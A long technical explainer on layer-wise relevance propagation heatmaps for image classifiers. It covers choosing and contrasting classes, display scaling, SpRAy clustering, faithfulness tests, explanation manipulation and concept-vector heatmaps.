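Heatmaps for different groups of images are easier to compare if they all explain the same class. Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-wise relevance propagation for explaining deep neural network decisions*, trained a network to distinguish brain scans of Alzheimer's patients from scans of healthy people, then explained the Alzheimer's score for everyone in the test set, which put all the heatmaps on one scale. Healthy people's scans also contained relevance for Alzheimer's, because their scores were typically between 0 and 0.5 rather than exactly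 zero. Red in a healthy person's heatmap therefore marks some evidence for the disease, which may have been too weak for the network to classify the person as a patient. Healthy people whom the network wrongly classified as patients had relevance in much the same areas as real patients, but less of it.

A third option is to explain a contrast, as in the last column of the table. In a heatmap of the difference between the two logits, the band-aid is red and the border is blue, which matches their effects on the probability. For more than two classes, Bassi and colleagues use the log-odds of the class probability $P_c$:

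$$\eta_c = \ln\frac{P_c}{1 - P_c}$$

With two classes, this is exactly the difference between the logits. With more, LRP needs a special rule for the last layer. Leaving out the small constants that keep it stable, the rule in Bassi and colleagues amounts to

$$R_j = \sum_{c' \neq c} \pi_{c'}\,(w_{jc} - w_{jc'})\,a_j, \qquad \pi_{c'} = \frac{e^{z_{c'}}}{\sum_{c'' \neq c} e^{z_{c''}}}$$

The rule compares class $c$ with each rival $c'$ and weights each comparison by $\pi_{c'}$, the rival's share of the probability not assigned to $c$. Close rivals therefore influence the heatmap most. The log-odds are zero when the probability of $c$ is 50%, so heatmaps tend to be faint when it is near 50%.

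A heatmap can have the wrong signs when it explains a class that the network rejected, because the logit for that class may be negative. Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −5 to the melanoma logit, which is then −2. LRP-0 correctly returns 3 and −5. The z-plus rule assigns the whole −2 to the only positive contributor, so the evidence for melanoma appears blue. Kohlbrenner and colleagues warn that LRP-$\alpha\beta$ can invert every sign in a heatmap in this way. Using LRP-0 or LRP-$\varepsilon$ in the last layer prevents this. Bassi and colleagues instead start the z-plus rule from the sum of the positive contributions, which is 3 in this example.

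The rule also affects how much red there is. Böhle and colleagues found that LRP-$\alpha\beta$ heatmaps became sparser as they raised $\beta$, the weight on negative contributions. They argue that a small damaged area surrounded by healthy tissue can lose relevance this way, because later layers process both together. In correctly classified patients, relevance in the hippocampus, a brain structure that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, had a correlation with hippocampal volume of −0.56 at $\beta = 0$ and −0.36 at $\beta = 1$. They therefore preferred $\beta = 0$, although those heatmaps show no evidence against the disease.

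### When every class gets the same heatmap

In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018), Gu, Yang and Tresp argued that LRP produces the same heatmap for every class, which would make choosing a class pointless. They used LRP to explain the three most probable classes for each image, plus a random group of ten classes, in AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, and the heatmaps were almost identical. For a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, the zebra heatmap and the elephant heatmap each highlighted both animals.

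They attribute this to the forward pass, which determines where relevance can go. A ReLU neuron that outputs zero receives no relevance, and a max-pooling layer sends all of its relevance to the input with the largest value. Neither rule depends on the class being explained, so the same neurons receive relevance for every class.

This explanation is incomplete, because the same neurons could still receive very different amounts of relevance. The propagation rule probably matters more. Gu and colleagues used z-plus in every layer except the first. This rule divides relevance into shares that are never negative, so each layer blends the relevance it receives. Suppose the zebra's relevance starts at one neuron and the elephant's at another. The first neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the left and 40% to the right, the second does the opposite, and the layers below repeat the pattern. After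 three layers, the zebra's relevance is split 50.4 to 49.6 and the elephant's 49.6 to 50.4, so the heatmaps look the same.

The remedy that Gu and colleagues proposed is contrastive LRP. It computes one heatmap $R$ for the class and another, $R_{\text{dual}}$, for its opposite, such as "not zebra", and keeps what is left after subtraction:

$$R_{\text{CLRP}} = \max(0,\; R - R_{\text{dual}})$$

One version builds the opposite heatmap by spreading the zebra's score evenly over all other classes. The other reverses the sign of the weights that lead into the zebra logit. The zebra heatmap and its opposite start from the same total, so neither needs rescaling before the subtraction.

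In the zebra and elephant photograph, the contrastive heatmaps marked only the animal whose class was being explained. On the ImageNet validation images, their strongest regions were inside the box around the object more often than with ordinary LRP. A second test covered a patch of 9 by 9 pixels at the strongest point and measured how far the score of the true class fell. In VGG-16, the score fell by 0.371 with ordinary LRP, only slightly more with the two contrastive versions (0.384 and 0.391), and by 0.081 with a random patch. Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that Gu and colleagues consider unable to distinguish classes, produced a drop of 0.448, so a large drop in this test is weak evidence that a method can distinguish them.

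Contrastive heatmaps have no blue regions because the formula replaces negative values with zero. Their values also no longer add up to the logit. Gu and colleagues concede that heatmaps for similar classes remain similar.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues instead solve the problem with a composite, which needs only one backward pass and keeps the negative relevance. In their photograph of a dog and a cat, the "Tiger Cat" heatmap then highlights the cat's fur pattern. The ReLU and pooling patterns are the same as before, so they can't have made the earlier heatmaps identical. Gu and colleagues' finding therefore holds for one way of running LRP, but that way is still in use. A quick precaution is to compute a second heatmap for an unrelated class. If it looks the same, the red regions show what is conspicuous in the image, not what supports the class.

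### A watermark that is red for one class and blue for the other

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained a ResNet-18 to tell smiling from unsmiling celebrities. They had added a watermark to the lower right corner of every photograph, usually bold if the person was smiling and faint if not. In the version with the strongest link, this held for 98% of the training images in each class. The network's accuracy was 51.3%, about the same as guessing, on a test set where bold and faint watermarks were equally common in both classes.

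In the heatmaps for "Smiling", a bold watermark is strongly red, and in some of them the network seems not to use the mouth at all. One photograph shows an unsmiling person with a bold watermark. In its heatmap for "Not Smiling", the mouth is red and the watermark is blue. The mouth counted toward the right answer, but the watermark counted against it and may have changed the prediction.

Both colours come from the same fault, so someone who looks only for red artifacts would find the fault in one class and miss it in the other. In the skin-lesion example, the dangerous case is a melanoma next to a band-aid, where the warning sign would be a blue band-aid in the melanoma heatmap.

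### Scaling and clipping

To draw a heatmap, software has to turn relevances into colours. It often does this by dividing them all by the largest absolute relevance in the image. Gu and colleagues point out that a single noisy pixel can set that maximum. The table shows how one such pixel affects a heatmap.

| Region | Pixels | Relevance per pixel | Total relevance | Divided by the maximum | Clipped at 0.02, then divided |
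|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stray pixel | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Band-aid | 400 | 0.01 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Mole | 1,000 | 0.004 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Ruler | 200 | −0.006 | −1.2 | −0.03 | −0.30 |

The band-aid holds 20 times as much relevance in total as the stray pixel, but after division by the maximum, its pixels have only 5% of the full colour and look neutral, as do the mole and the ruler. Clipping sets every value beyond a chosen limit to that limit. With a limit of 0.02, the band-aid becomes clearly red and the ruler clearly blue.

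Clipping can also mislead. With a limit of 0.004, the band-aid and the mole would both be fully red, although the band-aid has two and a half times as much relevance per pixel. A very low limit also makes faint noise look like strong evidence.

Even with a sensible limit, the colour shows relevance per pixel, not the total for a region. The mole and the band-aid contribute 4 units each, but the mole is paler because it is larger and its 4 units are spread over more pixels. Size was also a problem for Böhle and colleagues when they studied brain areas, because the summed relevance mostly reflected the size of the area. They therefore also reported relevance per unit of volume and the ratio to the average healthy person.

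The neutral colour must also represent zero. If the software stretches the colours from the lowest value to the highest, here from −0.006 to 0.2, the neutral colour represents 0.097 instead. The band-aid would then be blue, although its relevance is positive.

Scaling each heatmap separately shows its strongest pixel in full colour, however little relevance that pixel has. A band-aid with 0.4 units of relevance can therefore look the same as one with 4 units in another image. Comparing images requires using the same scale for all their heatmaps.

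### Reading thousands of heatmaps with SpRAy

A few heatmaps are not enough to clear a classifier, because the images that somebody happens to check may not contain the artifact. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), the clustering method of Lapuschkin and colleagues, lets a person inspect groups of similar heatmaps instead. It works as follows:

1. Compute the heatmap of one class for every image of that class. Mixing classes would mostly produce groups that match the classes.
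2. Shrink the heatmaps by adding up the relevance within each cell of a coarser grid. This saves time and makes small shifts in position matter less.
3. Compare the heatmaps in pairs. One common measure of similarity is $s_{ij} = \exp(-\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are two heatmaps and $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Keep only each heatmap's links to its nearest neighbours and set the rest to zero.
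4. Form the matrix $L = I - D^{-1}S$, where $S$ holds the similarities and $D$ holds the row sums of $S$ on its diagonal. The eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues give each heatmap a short list of coordinates, called the spectral embedding. A jump in the sorted eigenvalues suggests how many groups there are.
5. Group the heatmaps by these coordinates with a standard clustering algorithm, and draw them as points in a plane with t-SNE or UMAP, two methods that try to keep similar items close together.
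6. Look at images from each group and decide what they have in common.

Delzer and Bender illustrate the result with handwritten zeros, half of which they coloured red. The heatmaps formed two separate groups, one where the network relied on colour and one where it relied on shape.

Clustering the heatmaps can reveal more than clustering the images. In recordings of the Atari games *Breakout* and *Video Pinball*, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the heatmaps separated important phases of play more clearly than the game frames did.

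Inspecting every class by hand is impractical for a collection like ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. Anders and colleagues therefore added a score for how well a class's groups separate, which compares the spread between groups with the spread within them. They average this score over several clusterings and inspect the highest-scoring classes first. They also draw the plane from the spectral embedding, so the groups a person sees closely match the ones the algorithm found.

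### Artifacts that move about the image

SpRAy compares heatmaps position by position, so it has trouble with an artifact that can appear anywhere. For example, a heatmap with four cells might be (4, 2, 0, 0) when a band-aid is on the left, where the 2 comes from the mole. With the band-aid on the right, the heatmap is (0, 2, 0, 4), and without a band-aid it is (0, 2, 0, 0). The two band-aid heatmaps are about 5.7 apart, but each is only 4 away from the heatmap without a band-aid, so the clustering would not group the two band-aid heatmaps together.

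The solution is to cluster latent relevance, the relevance that LRP assigns to a hidden layer before it reaches the pixels. Taking the highest relevance in each channel of that layer discards position. If one channel responds to band-aids and another to moles, this gives (4, 2) for both band-aid images and (0, 2) for the third.

Pahde and colleagues compared clustering input heatmaps with clustering latent relevance on the melanoma images of ISIC 2019. They used a ResNet-50 and took the latent relevance after the third of its four groups of blocks. Clustering the input heatmaps revealed artifacts that stay in place, such as the black circle that some microscopes leave around the lesion. Clustering the latent relevance revealed the circle too, and also a group of images with rulers. Those ruler images were scattered across the plane when the input heatmaps were clustered.

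Neither version shows whether a group is a problem. An unusual group may reflect a valid but rare medical sign, so Pahde and colleagues leave that judgment to experts.

### Complex features and very small groups

Delzer and Bender tested whether SpRAy could identify which images contained an artifact, because many methods of repairing a network need that information. The test was hard because most of their datasets had 1,000 images, and the rarest combinations of class and artifact had only ten.

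SpRAy worked well on synthetic pictures of small squares, where the artifact was the background's brightness. On the smiling faces with the strongest link, it put 30 images in the group of unsmiling people with bold watermarks, but only six belonged there. For a network trained to recognise blond hair, where the artifact was the person's gender, it produced no usable groups.

Sometimes the groups reflected another feature of the data and did not reveal the artifact under study. In microscope images of tissue from two hospitals, SpRAy picked out a few images with a black bar instead of separating the images by the hospitals' different colour casts. The blond-hair images often formed groups by background colour. Both features happened to correlate with the class in these small samples, so the network may have used them.

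The clustering algorithms almost never produced usable groups, possibly because the groups differed so much in size. Delzer and Bender had to draw the boundaries by hand on t-SNE and UMAP plots. UMAP separated the groups more sharply but tended to break the large group into pieces, which could mislead someone who doesn't know how many groups to expect. The choice of layer mattered most. A middle layer worked best for background brightness, and layers near the output worked best for the more complex artifacts. Delzer and Bender knew what they were looking for when they tuned these settings, and they doubt that someone without that knowledge could get the same results.

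Ten images is a small sample, and the watermark appeared in every photograph, varying only in strength. Band-aids in the skin-lesion data are an easier target because they are either present or absent, and there are many of them.

Delzer and Bender concluded that SpRAy depends more on whether heatmaps are consistent within a group and distinct between groups than on how good each heatmap looks. Some heatmaps of faces were easy to read but clustered badly, while rougher heatmaps of the squares clustered well.

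## Testing whether a heatmap reflects what the network uses

A heatmap can be easy to read and still misrepresent the network. A heatmap that colors a mole red looks right to a dermatologist whether or not the network relied on the mole. Samek and colleagues call an explanation faithful if its relevance values indicate how much each feature contributed to the decision, and consider one useless if it does not highlight the features the model uses.

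Nobody knows exactly which features a real network uses, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. They change the image, change the network, or build artificial data for which they know the right answer.

### Deleting regions in order of relevance

If a heatmap is faithful, removing its reddest regions should lower the score quickly. Region perturbation tests this as follows:

1. Divide the image into patches and rank them by their total relevance.
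2. Replace the top patch with a neutral filling, such as grey, noise or a blurred copy of the patch, and run the network again.
3. Do the same with the next patch, and so on, recording the score each time.
4. Average the drop in the score over all steps and compare it with the average drop for a random order.

Suppose a nevus logit of 10 consists of 5 units from a band-aid, 3 from the mole and 2 from the skin. Deleting them in that order lowers the logit to 5, 2 and 0, an average drop from 10 of 7.7. The opposite order gives an average drop of 5.7, and random orders give 6.7 on average. The score depends only on the ranking, so a heatmap with relevances of 9, 0.6 and 0.4 would get the same score as the correct one with 5, 3 and 2.

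In the original version, called pixel flipping, Bach and colleagues changed single pixels of handwritten digits. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues tested three convolutional networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, replacing the 30 most relevant regions of each photograph with patches from a blurred copy. Several LRP variants did much better than the plain gradient, the gradient times the input, and Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients between a blank image and the real one.

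Insertion is the reverse test. It starts from a blank image, adds the most relevant pixels first and measures how quickly the network's confidence rises. The combined scores that Otsuki and colleagues reported for ResNet-50 in 2024 are the insertion score minus the deletion score, and the two scores lead to different conclusions. The table gives the area under each confidence curve in percent, where higher is better for insertion and lower is better for deletion.

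| Method | ImageNet: insertion | ImageNet: deletion | Bird species: insertion | Bird species: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LRP | 9.5 | 8.3 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 5.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 11.5 | 5.7 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 49.7 | 12.6 | 50.8 | 5.5 |
| LRP adapted to skip connections | 56.3 | 1.8 | 59.5 | 1.4 |

Ordinary LRP scored better than Grad-CAM on deletion but much worse on insertion. On the bird photographs, Guided Backpropagation and the adapted LRP had the same deletion score, although their insertion scores were 4.2 and 59.5 respectively. Noisy heatmaps probably do well on deletion because the test then removes pixels scattered all over the image, which ruins its texture whether or not those pixels mattered. A good deletion score alone is therefore weak evidence that a heatmap reflects what the network uses.

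### The objection that deletion creates unnatural images

Covering part of a photograph with a grey square makes it unlike anything in the training data, so if the score falls, the cause may be the missing content or the square itself. Nauta and colleagues had the same problem when they added content instead of removing it. The patches they pasted into images disrupted the predictions even of the network that had never learned to rely on them.

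Figures in Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, suggest how large the effect can be. Blanking out the most damaging patch lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 41.9%. After further training on images, half of which had one random patch blanked out, the network's accuracy was 76.9% on intact images and 54.0% with the most damaging patch blanked out. Getting the network used to blank patches removed about a third of the drop, although the extra training may also have taught it to rely on other evidence.

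An older remedy called ROAR retrains the network on images with the same deletions. This produces a separate network for each heatmap method, and none of them is the network under test. The deletions can also reveal the class. If a heatmap marks band-aids precisely, deleting them leaves band-aid-shaped holes, and the retrained network can learn to associate these holes with the class "melanocytic nevus". The deleted pixels then seem unimportant.

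Hesse and colleagues avoid both problems by using one further-trained network for all methods and choosing the blank patches at random. They blank out one patch at a time and compute the rank correlation between each patch's total relevance and the resulting drop in the logit. Across 23 methods, signed relevance often did better than absolute relevance. The extra training took about seven hours for a ResNet-50.

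Deleting one patch at a time can miss redundant evidence. If a photograph shows two band-aids and the network needs only one of them to classify it, deleting either one alone doesn't change the result. Region perturbation would eventually remove both.

### Randomising the network's weights

If a heatmap explains a trained network, destroying what the network has learned should change the heatmap. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes two tests based on this idea. One replaces the weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input, and compares the heatmaps before and after. The other trains a second network on shuffled labels until it has memorised them, then compares its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

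Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values during the backward pass, produced nearly the same heatmap no matter how many layers were random. Gradient times input gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized, but the signs were scrambled, which absolute values would not show, and the rank correlation between the signed heatmaps dropped to zero almost immediately.

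Adebayo and colleagues did not test LRP separately, but they noted that LRP-$\varepsilon$ is equivalent to gradient times input in ReLU networks without biases. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) tested several LRP rules on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network. With the z-plus rule, the heatmaps hardly changed even when convolutional layers were randomized. They were also almost identical for different classes, as in the experiments by Gu and colleagues. LRP-0 passed the randomization test. LRP-$\alpha\beta$ with the common setting $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ had the same fault as z-plus. Only much larger values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ reduced it, and they made the heatmaps noisy.

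### Why z-plus heatmaps ignore the upper layers

With the z-plus rule, each backward step multiplies the relevance by a matrix $Z_l$ that has no negative entries and whose columns each sum to 1. If $r$ is the relevance at some upper layer $n$, the heatmap is

$$R = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\, r$$

Multiplying by a non-negative matrix produces weighted averages of its columns. Averages lie between the things averaged, so the columns of the product move closer together with each layer. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the product approaches a matrix of rank 1, in which every column is a multiple of the same vector $c$:

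$$Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n \approx c\,\gamma^\top \quad\Rightarrow\quad R \approx c\,(\gamma^\top r)$$

The term in brackets is a single number, so the upper layers can scale the whole heatmap or reverse its sign, but the lower layers alone determine its pattern.

The 60–40 split in the zebra and elephant example is a small case of this. After three layers, the columns of the product are (0.504, 0.496) and (0.496, 0.504), so an upper-layer relevance of (10, 0) becomes (5.04, 4.96). If randomising the top changes the upper-layer relevance to (0, −7), it becomes (−3.47, −3.53). After scaling for display, the two heatmaps differ only in colour.

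Negative entries prevent this. With LRP-0, the columns might be (3, −2) and (−2, 3), which also sum to 1. Each layer then multiplies the difference between the two neurons by 5, whereas z-plus shrank it to a fifth. This preserves information from the upper layers but also amplifies small irregularities, which fits the noisy look of LRP-0 heatmaps.

The theorem excludes neurons that draw on entirely separate inputs. Distant positions in a convolutional layer have separate inputs, so the columns converge quickly within a neighbourhood but slowly across the image. This explains how composites behave, such as the one Sixt and colleagues used in VGG-16, with LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and LRP-$\alpha\beta$ below. Randomising the weights changed how strong each area of the heatmap was, but not which details appeared within it. Such a heatmap can show that a band-aid mattered more than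 the mole, but its fine detail gives little evidence about whether the band-aid's colour or its edge was responsible.

The composite did not solve the problem in ResNet-50. Only the last layer is fully connected, and the last convolutional layers operate on a 7 by 7 grid, so a few steps mix relevance across the whole image. The composite that Bareeva and colleagues used for ResNet-18 also applies z-plus in nearly every layer. Comparing heatmaps for two classes is therefore particularly important with ResNets.

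Sixt and colleagues suggest that this fault may do little harm in the Alzheimer's study by Böhle and colleagues, because local features predict the disease and a scan contains little conflicting evidence. The fault matters more when an image does contain conflicting evidence, such as a melanoma beside a band-aid.

### Objections to the randomisation test

Binder and colleagues noticed that the two kinds of test rank heatmap methods differently. LRP and Guided Backpropagation scored better than the gradient methods when image regions were deleted, but worse when the network's weights were randomised. They argue that this discrepancy is partly due to flaws in the randomisation test.

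One problem is the measure of similarity. The usual choice is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two heatmaps within a small window, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a constant. Pure noise has a covariance of about zero, so it gets a nearly perfect score for change. A method that drew random dots without ever consulting the network would win, and noisy gradients benefit from the same effect.

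The other problem is that a partly randomised network keeps much of its behaviour. If the untouched lower layers don't respond to a lake in the background, no set of upper weights can make the lake affect the output, and a faithful heatmap should leave it blank before and after randomisation. Skip connections also carry information around the random layers. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late convolution in a ResNet-34, the logits still correlated strongly with the original ones, so the LRP heatmap should have stayed similar, as it did.

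Large activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose two groups have the same number of neurons, but the activations in one are ten times as large, and the next weights are random with a mean of zero. By the paper's formula, the chance that both groups contribute positively and the group with smaller activations contributes more is at most about 3%. Regions that strongly activate the lower layers therefore usually stay prominent.

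Binder and colleagues conclude that randomisation should be used only as a pass-or-fail check of whether the heatmap responds to the weights, not to rank the methods that pass. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, report that the outcome also depends on the task. On images they built with several objects, only one of which determined the label, even Guided Backpropagation passed.

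These objections weaken the case against LRP in general, but they don't vindicate z-plus. Identical heatmaps for two classes are a fault even in a network that hasn't been randomised. Also, the LRP example that Binder and colleagues show for VGG-16 uses LRP-$\gamma$ and LRP-0, not z-plus throughout.

In a third account, *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) argues that z-plus and Guided Backpropagation partly redraw the input. A ReLU neuron is active only if its weights point roughly the same way as its input. Adding up the weights of many active neurons, without the negative terms that would cancel them, therefore gives something that resembles the input. This works even better with random weights than with trained ones, which explains why a bird remains visible in a random network's heatmap.

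They tested their account against the other two. Setting nearly all the upper weights to zero changed the heatmaps much more than randomising them did, which they see as evidence against Sixt and colleagues' explanation, but a layer with so few connections may be an exception to the rank-1 theorem. They also sent relevance back from only the largest or only the smallest activations of a layer. From high layers, both gave the same heatmap, so the size of the activations can't be the whole explanation, though convergence to rank 1 would also produce this result.

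Zheng's and Sixt's accounts both imply that sharp outlines in a z-plus heatmap may come from the photograph and are not evidence that the network used them.

### Synthetic images with known causes

Researchers can remove an object cleanly from an artificial image and measure what it contributed. For *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) rendered 50,500 images of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. The training images include birds with missing parts, so removing a beak doesn't produce an image unlike those the network was trained on.

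The benchmark scores heatmaps from 0 to 1 in three respects. Completeness measures whether the heatmap finds the parts that are enough to decide the class, without marking irrelevant ones. Correctness measures how well the heatmap's ranking of the parts matches their ranking by how much the logit drops when each part is missing. The score is the rank correlation $\rho$ rescaled to $(1 + \rho)/2$, so 0.5 means no correlation. Contrastivity measures whether heatmaps for two different species highlight the parts that belong to each.

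The LRP method in the comparison is that of Chefer, Gur and Wolf, an adaptation to vision transformers that predates AttnLRP and also uses gradients of the attention weights. These are the results for the transformer ViT-B/16:

| Method | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer LRP | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
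| RISE (random masking) | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

Chefer LRP had the best mean on this network. Its lead over Integrated Gradients is small, given that training the same transformer twice changed the Integrated Gradients mean by 0.035. Chefer LRP's correctness of 0.74 corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.48. The heatmaps identified the parts that mattered well but ranked their importance much less reliably. All the methods had this weakness to some degree.

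Hesse and colleagues did not run LRP on convolutional networks, but they did test gradient times input, which LRP-0 closely matches in ReLU networks. Its mean score was 0.69 on VGG-16 and 0.64 on ResNet-50, compared with 0.86 and 0.69 for Grad-CAM. LRP-0 would therefore score poorly on these networks, but the benchmark does not show how a composite would do.

The birds are much simpler than skin lesions, and the correctness score is based on removing only one part at a time. A practitioner can build a more realistic test by adding an artificial mark to one class of the real data and training a network on the modified dataset. If pasting the mark into other images changes that network's predictions, its heatmaps should show the mark in red.

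### Heatmaps altered while predictions stay the same

All these tests assume that nobody has tampered with the image or the network. In *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame*, Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) altered images imperceptibly. The predictions stayed nearly the same, but the heatmaps showed a pattern the researchers had chosen. Christopher Anders and colleagues achieved the same effect by altering the network in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020). Sixt and colleagues mention similar attacks on other methods, including a biased classifier built to hide its bias from LIME and SHAP, two popular explanation tools.

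A network's heatmaps can change while its predictions stay the same. Suppose two corner pixels both have the value 1 in every photograph of a collection, and somebody adds 50 times the first pixel to the nevus logit and subtracts 50 times the second. The two terms cancel, so no prediction changes, but LRP-0 now assigns 50 to one corner and −50 to the other. When the heatmap is divided by its largest value, a band-aid with 4 units of relevance gets 8% of the full colour. The relevances still add up to the logit, and LRP describes the altered formula correctly, but the heatmap no longer shows what distinguishes one photograph from another.

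Some mitigations, such as the one by Bassi and colleagues, train a network to produce good heatmaps by penalising relevance in unwanted regions. Training can lower this penalty by making the band-aid less red in the heatmap while leaving the network just as dependent on it. A clean heatmap from such a network therefore shows that the penalty worked, but not that the network has stopped relying on the band-aid. The best evidence for that is the network's predictions on images with the band-aid added or removed. Heatmaps from a method that wasn't used in training are a useful but weaker check.

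### An order of checks

The cheap checks come first, because a heatmap that fails one of them doesn't merit the expensive ones.

1. Compare the total relevance with the logit. A large gap that biases and stabilisers can't explain points to an error in the software or a missing rule.
2. Compute the heatmap for an unrelated class. If the two look alike apart from their strength or sign, use a composite with fewer z-plus layers.
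3. Randomise the last layer, then a few more, and compare the signed heatmaps. Treat the result as pass or fail.
4. Delete patches in order of relevance on a few hundred images, with a blurred filling, and compare the drop with that for random orders. Run the insertion test as well.
5. Remove the suspected artifact from some images and paste it into others, then compare the change in the logit with the relevance on the artifact. Paste a harmless object of the same size as a control.

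The last check matters more than the other four combined when a network has been trained on its own heatmaps or comes from an untrusted source.

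## Building a CAV-predictor and computing its heatmap

Building a CAV-predictor, as Anders and colleagues call their concept detector, and computing its heatmap take six steps:

1. Collect images with the concept and images without it, from the same class where possible.
2. Choose a layer of the network.
3. Run every image through the network up to that layer and store the latent activations.
4. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations. Its weights form the CAV $v$, and its constant is the bias $b$.
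5. Discard all the layers after the chosen one and attach the linear classifier in their place.
6. Run a new image through the shortened network, then run LRP from the concept score back to the pixels.

Only the small linear classifier needs training, and the layers before the cut stay as they were.

### Choosing the images and the layer

The two sets of images should differ in the concept and in as little else as possible. Suppose a layer has one unit for band-aids and one for a mole's pigment pattern, with average activations of (4, 3) for nevi with a band-aid, (0, 3) for nevi without one and (0, 1) for melanomas. The two groups of nevi differ by (4, 0), which is only in the band-aid unit. If the comparison group is instead an equal mix of plain nevi and melanomas, its average is (0, 2) and the difference is (4, 1). The resulting direction then includes some of the pigment pattern, so part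 of the mole would turn red in the heatmap.

A CAV fitted within one class may not work well for other classes. Anders and colleagues fitted CAVs for coloured digits within a single digit class and used them to correct networks on all ten digits. The results varied widely, which they attributed to CAVs that did not transfer well to other classes.

Missing labels also make the CAV less accurate, because an overlooked band-aid among the negative examples is treated as skin without one. Pahde and colleagues therefore work in rounds. They fit a CAV on a small labelled set, sort the other images by concept score, correct the labels of the highest-scoring ones by hand and fit the CAV again. Among skin photographs labelled as free of rulers, the examples they show from the top 1% of scores did contain rulers. The same happened with pacemakers in chest X-rays.

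Simple features such as colours are often easiest to separate in early layers, and objects in later ones. In the X-ray networks, CAVs from layers near the output could detect pacemakers, but those from early layers could not. The best layer for detecting a concept is not always the best for locating it, so it makes sense to fit CAVs at several layers and compare their heatmaps.

### Fitting the classifier

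The usual classifier is a linear support vector machine (SVM). With labels $t_i = 1$ for images that contain the concept and $t_i = -1$ for the rest, it minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert v \rVert^2 + \eta \sum_i \max\big(0,\; 1 - t_i\,(v^\top a_i + b)\big)$$

The sum penalises images that lie on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The first term keeps the weights small, and $\eta$ sets the balance between the two.

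Accuracy has to be measured on images that were not used to fit the classifier, because success on the training images means little. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) fitted logistic regression classifiers for 148 kinds of object in a late layer of ResNet-50, using 50 images with the object and 50 without. That layer computes about 100,000 values per image. With so many values and so few images, the classifiers separated the training images perfectly for every object.

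Perfect separation also makes the length of $v$ meaningless, because the weights can grow indefinitely unless large weights are penalized. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues divide both $v$ and $b$ by the length of $v$, without moving the decision boundary. Even then, a concept score is not on the same scale as a class logit, so relevance magnitudes in a CAV-predictor heatmap are not comparable with those in a class heatmap.

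### The starting relevance

Leaving the bias aside for now, the concept score is the inner product of the activations and the CAV, $s = \sum_j a_j v_j$. LRP starts with the whole score at the output and divides it among the units of the chosen layer. LRP-0 gives

$$R_j = \frac{a_j v_j}{\sum_i a_i v_i}\, s = a_j v_j$$

because the denominator is $s$ itself. For the whole layer at once, this is

$$R_l = a \circ v$$

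where $\circ$ means multiplication element by element. Software therefore doesn't need to build the shortened network at all. It can compute $a \circ v$, enter the result as the relevance of layer $l$ and continue from there to the pixels.

For example, if a layer has three units with activations $a = (2, 1, 3)$ and the CAV is $v = (0.8, -0.6, 0)$, the starting relevance is $(1.6, -0.6, 0)$, which adds up to the score of 1.0. The third unit is the most active but gets no relevance because its CAV component is 0.

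Using the z-plus rule for this step would turn $(1.6, -0.6, 0)$ into $(1, 0, 0)$ and erase the evidence against the concept. Below the cut, LRP uses a composite, as it does for a class heatmap. Bareeva and colleagues use the z-plus and flat rules there, which preserve sign, so all the blue in the heatmap comes from negative weights in the CAV.

This assumes activations recorded after the ReLU, which are never negative. Before the ReLU, a unit might have an activation of −2 and a CAV weight of −0.5. Its relevance would be +1, and the heatmap would show red for a unit whose activation the ReLU then sets to zero.

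### What red and blue mean here

Red regions raised the concept score, and blue regions lowered it. The colours don't show how a region affected the class score, because the later layers may not use what the CAV detects.

An image without the concept also gets a heatmap. With the CAV from the three-unit example and activations of $(0.5, 2, 3)$, the starting relevance is $(0.4, -1.2, 0)$ and the score is −0.8. Some regions may still be red because the first unit is slightly active. If the software scales positive and negative values separately or hides the negative ones, this weak red can look as if the concept was detected, so the score should appear next to the heatmap.

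### One weight per position or one per channel

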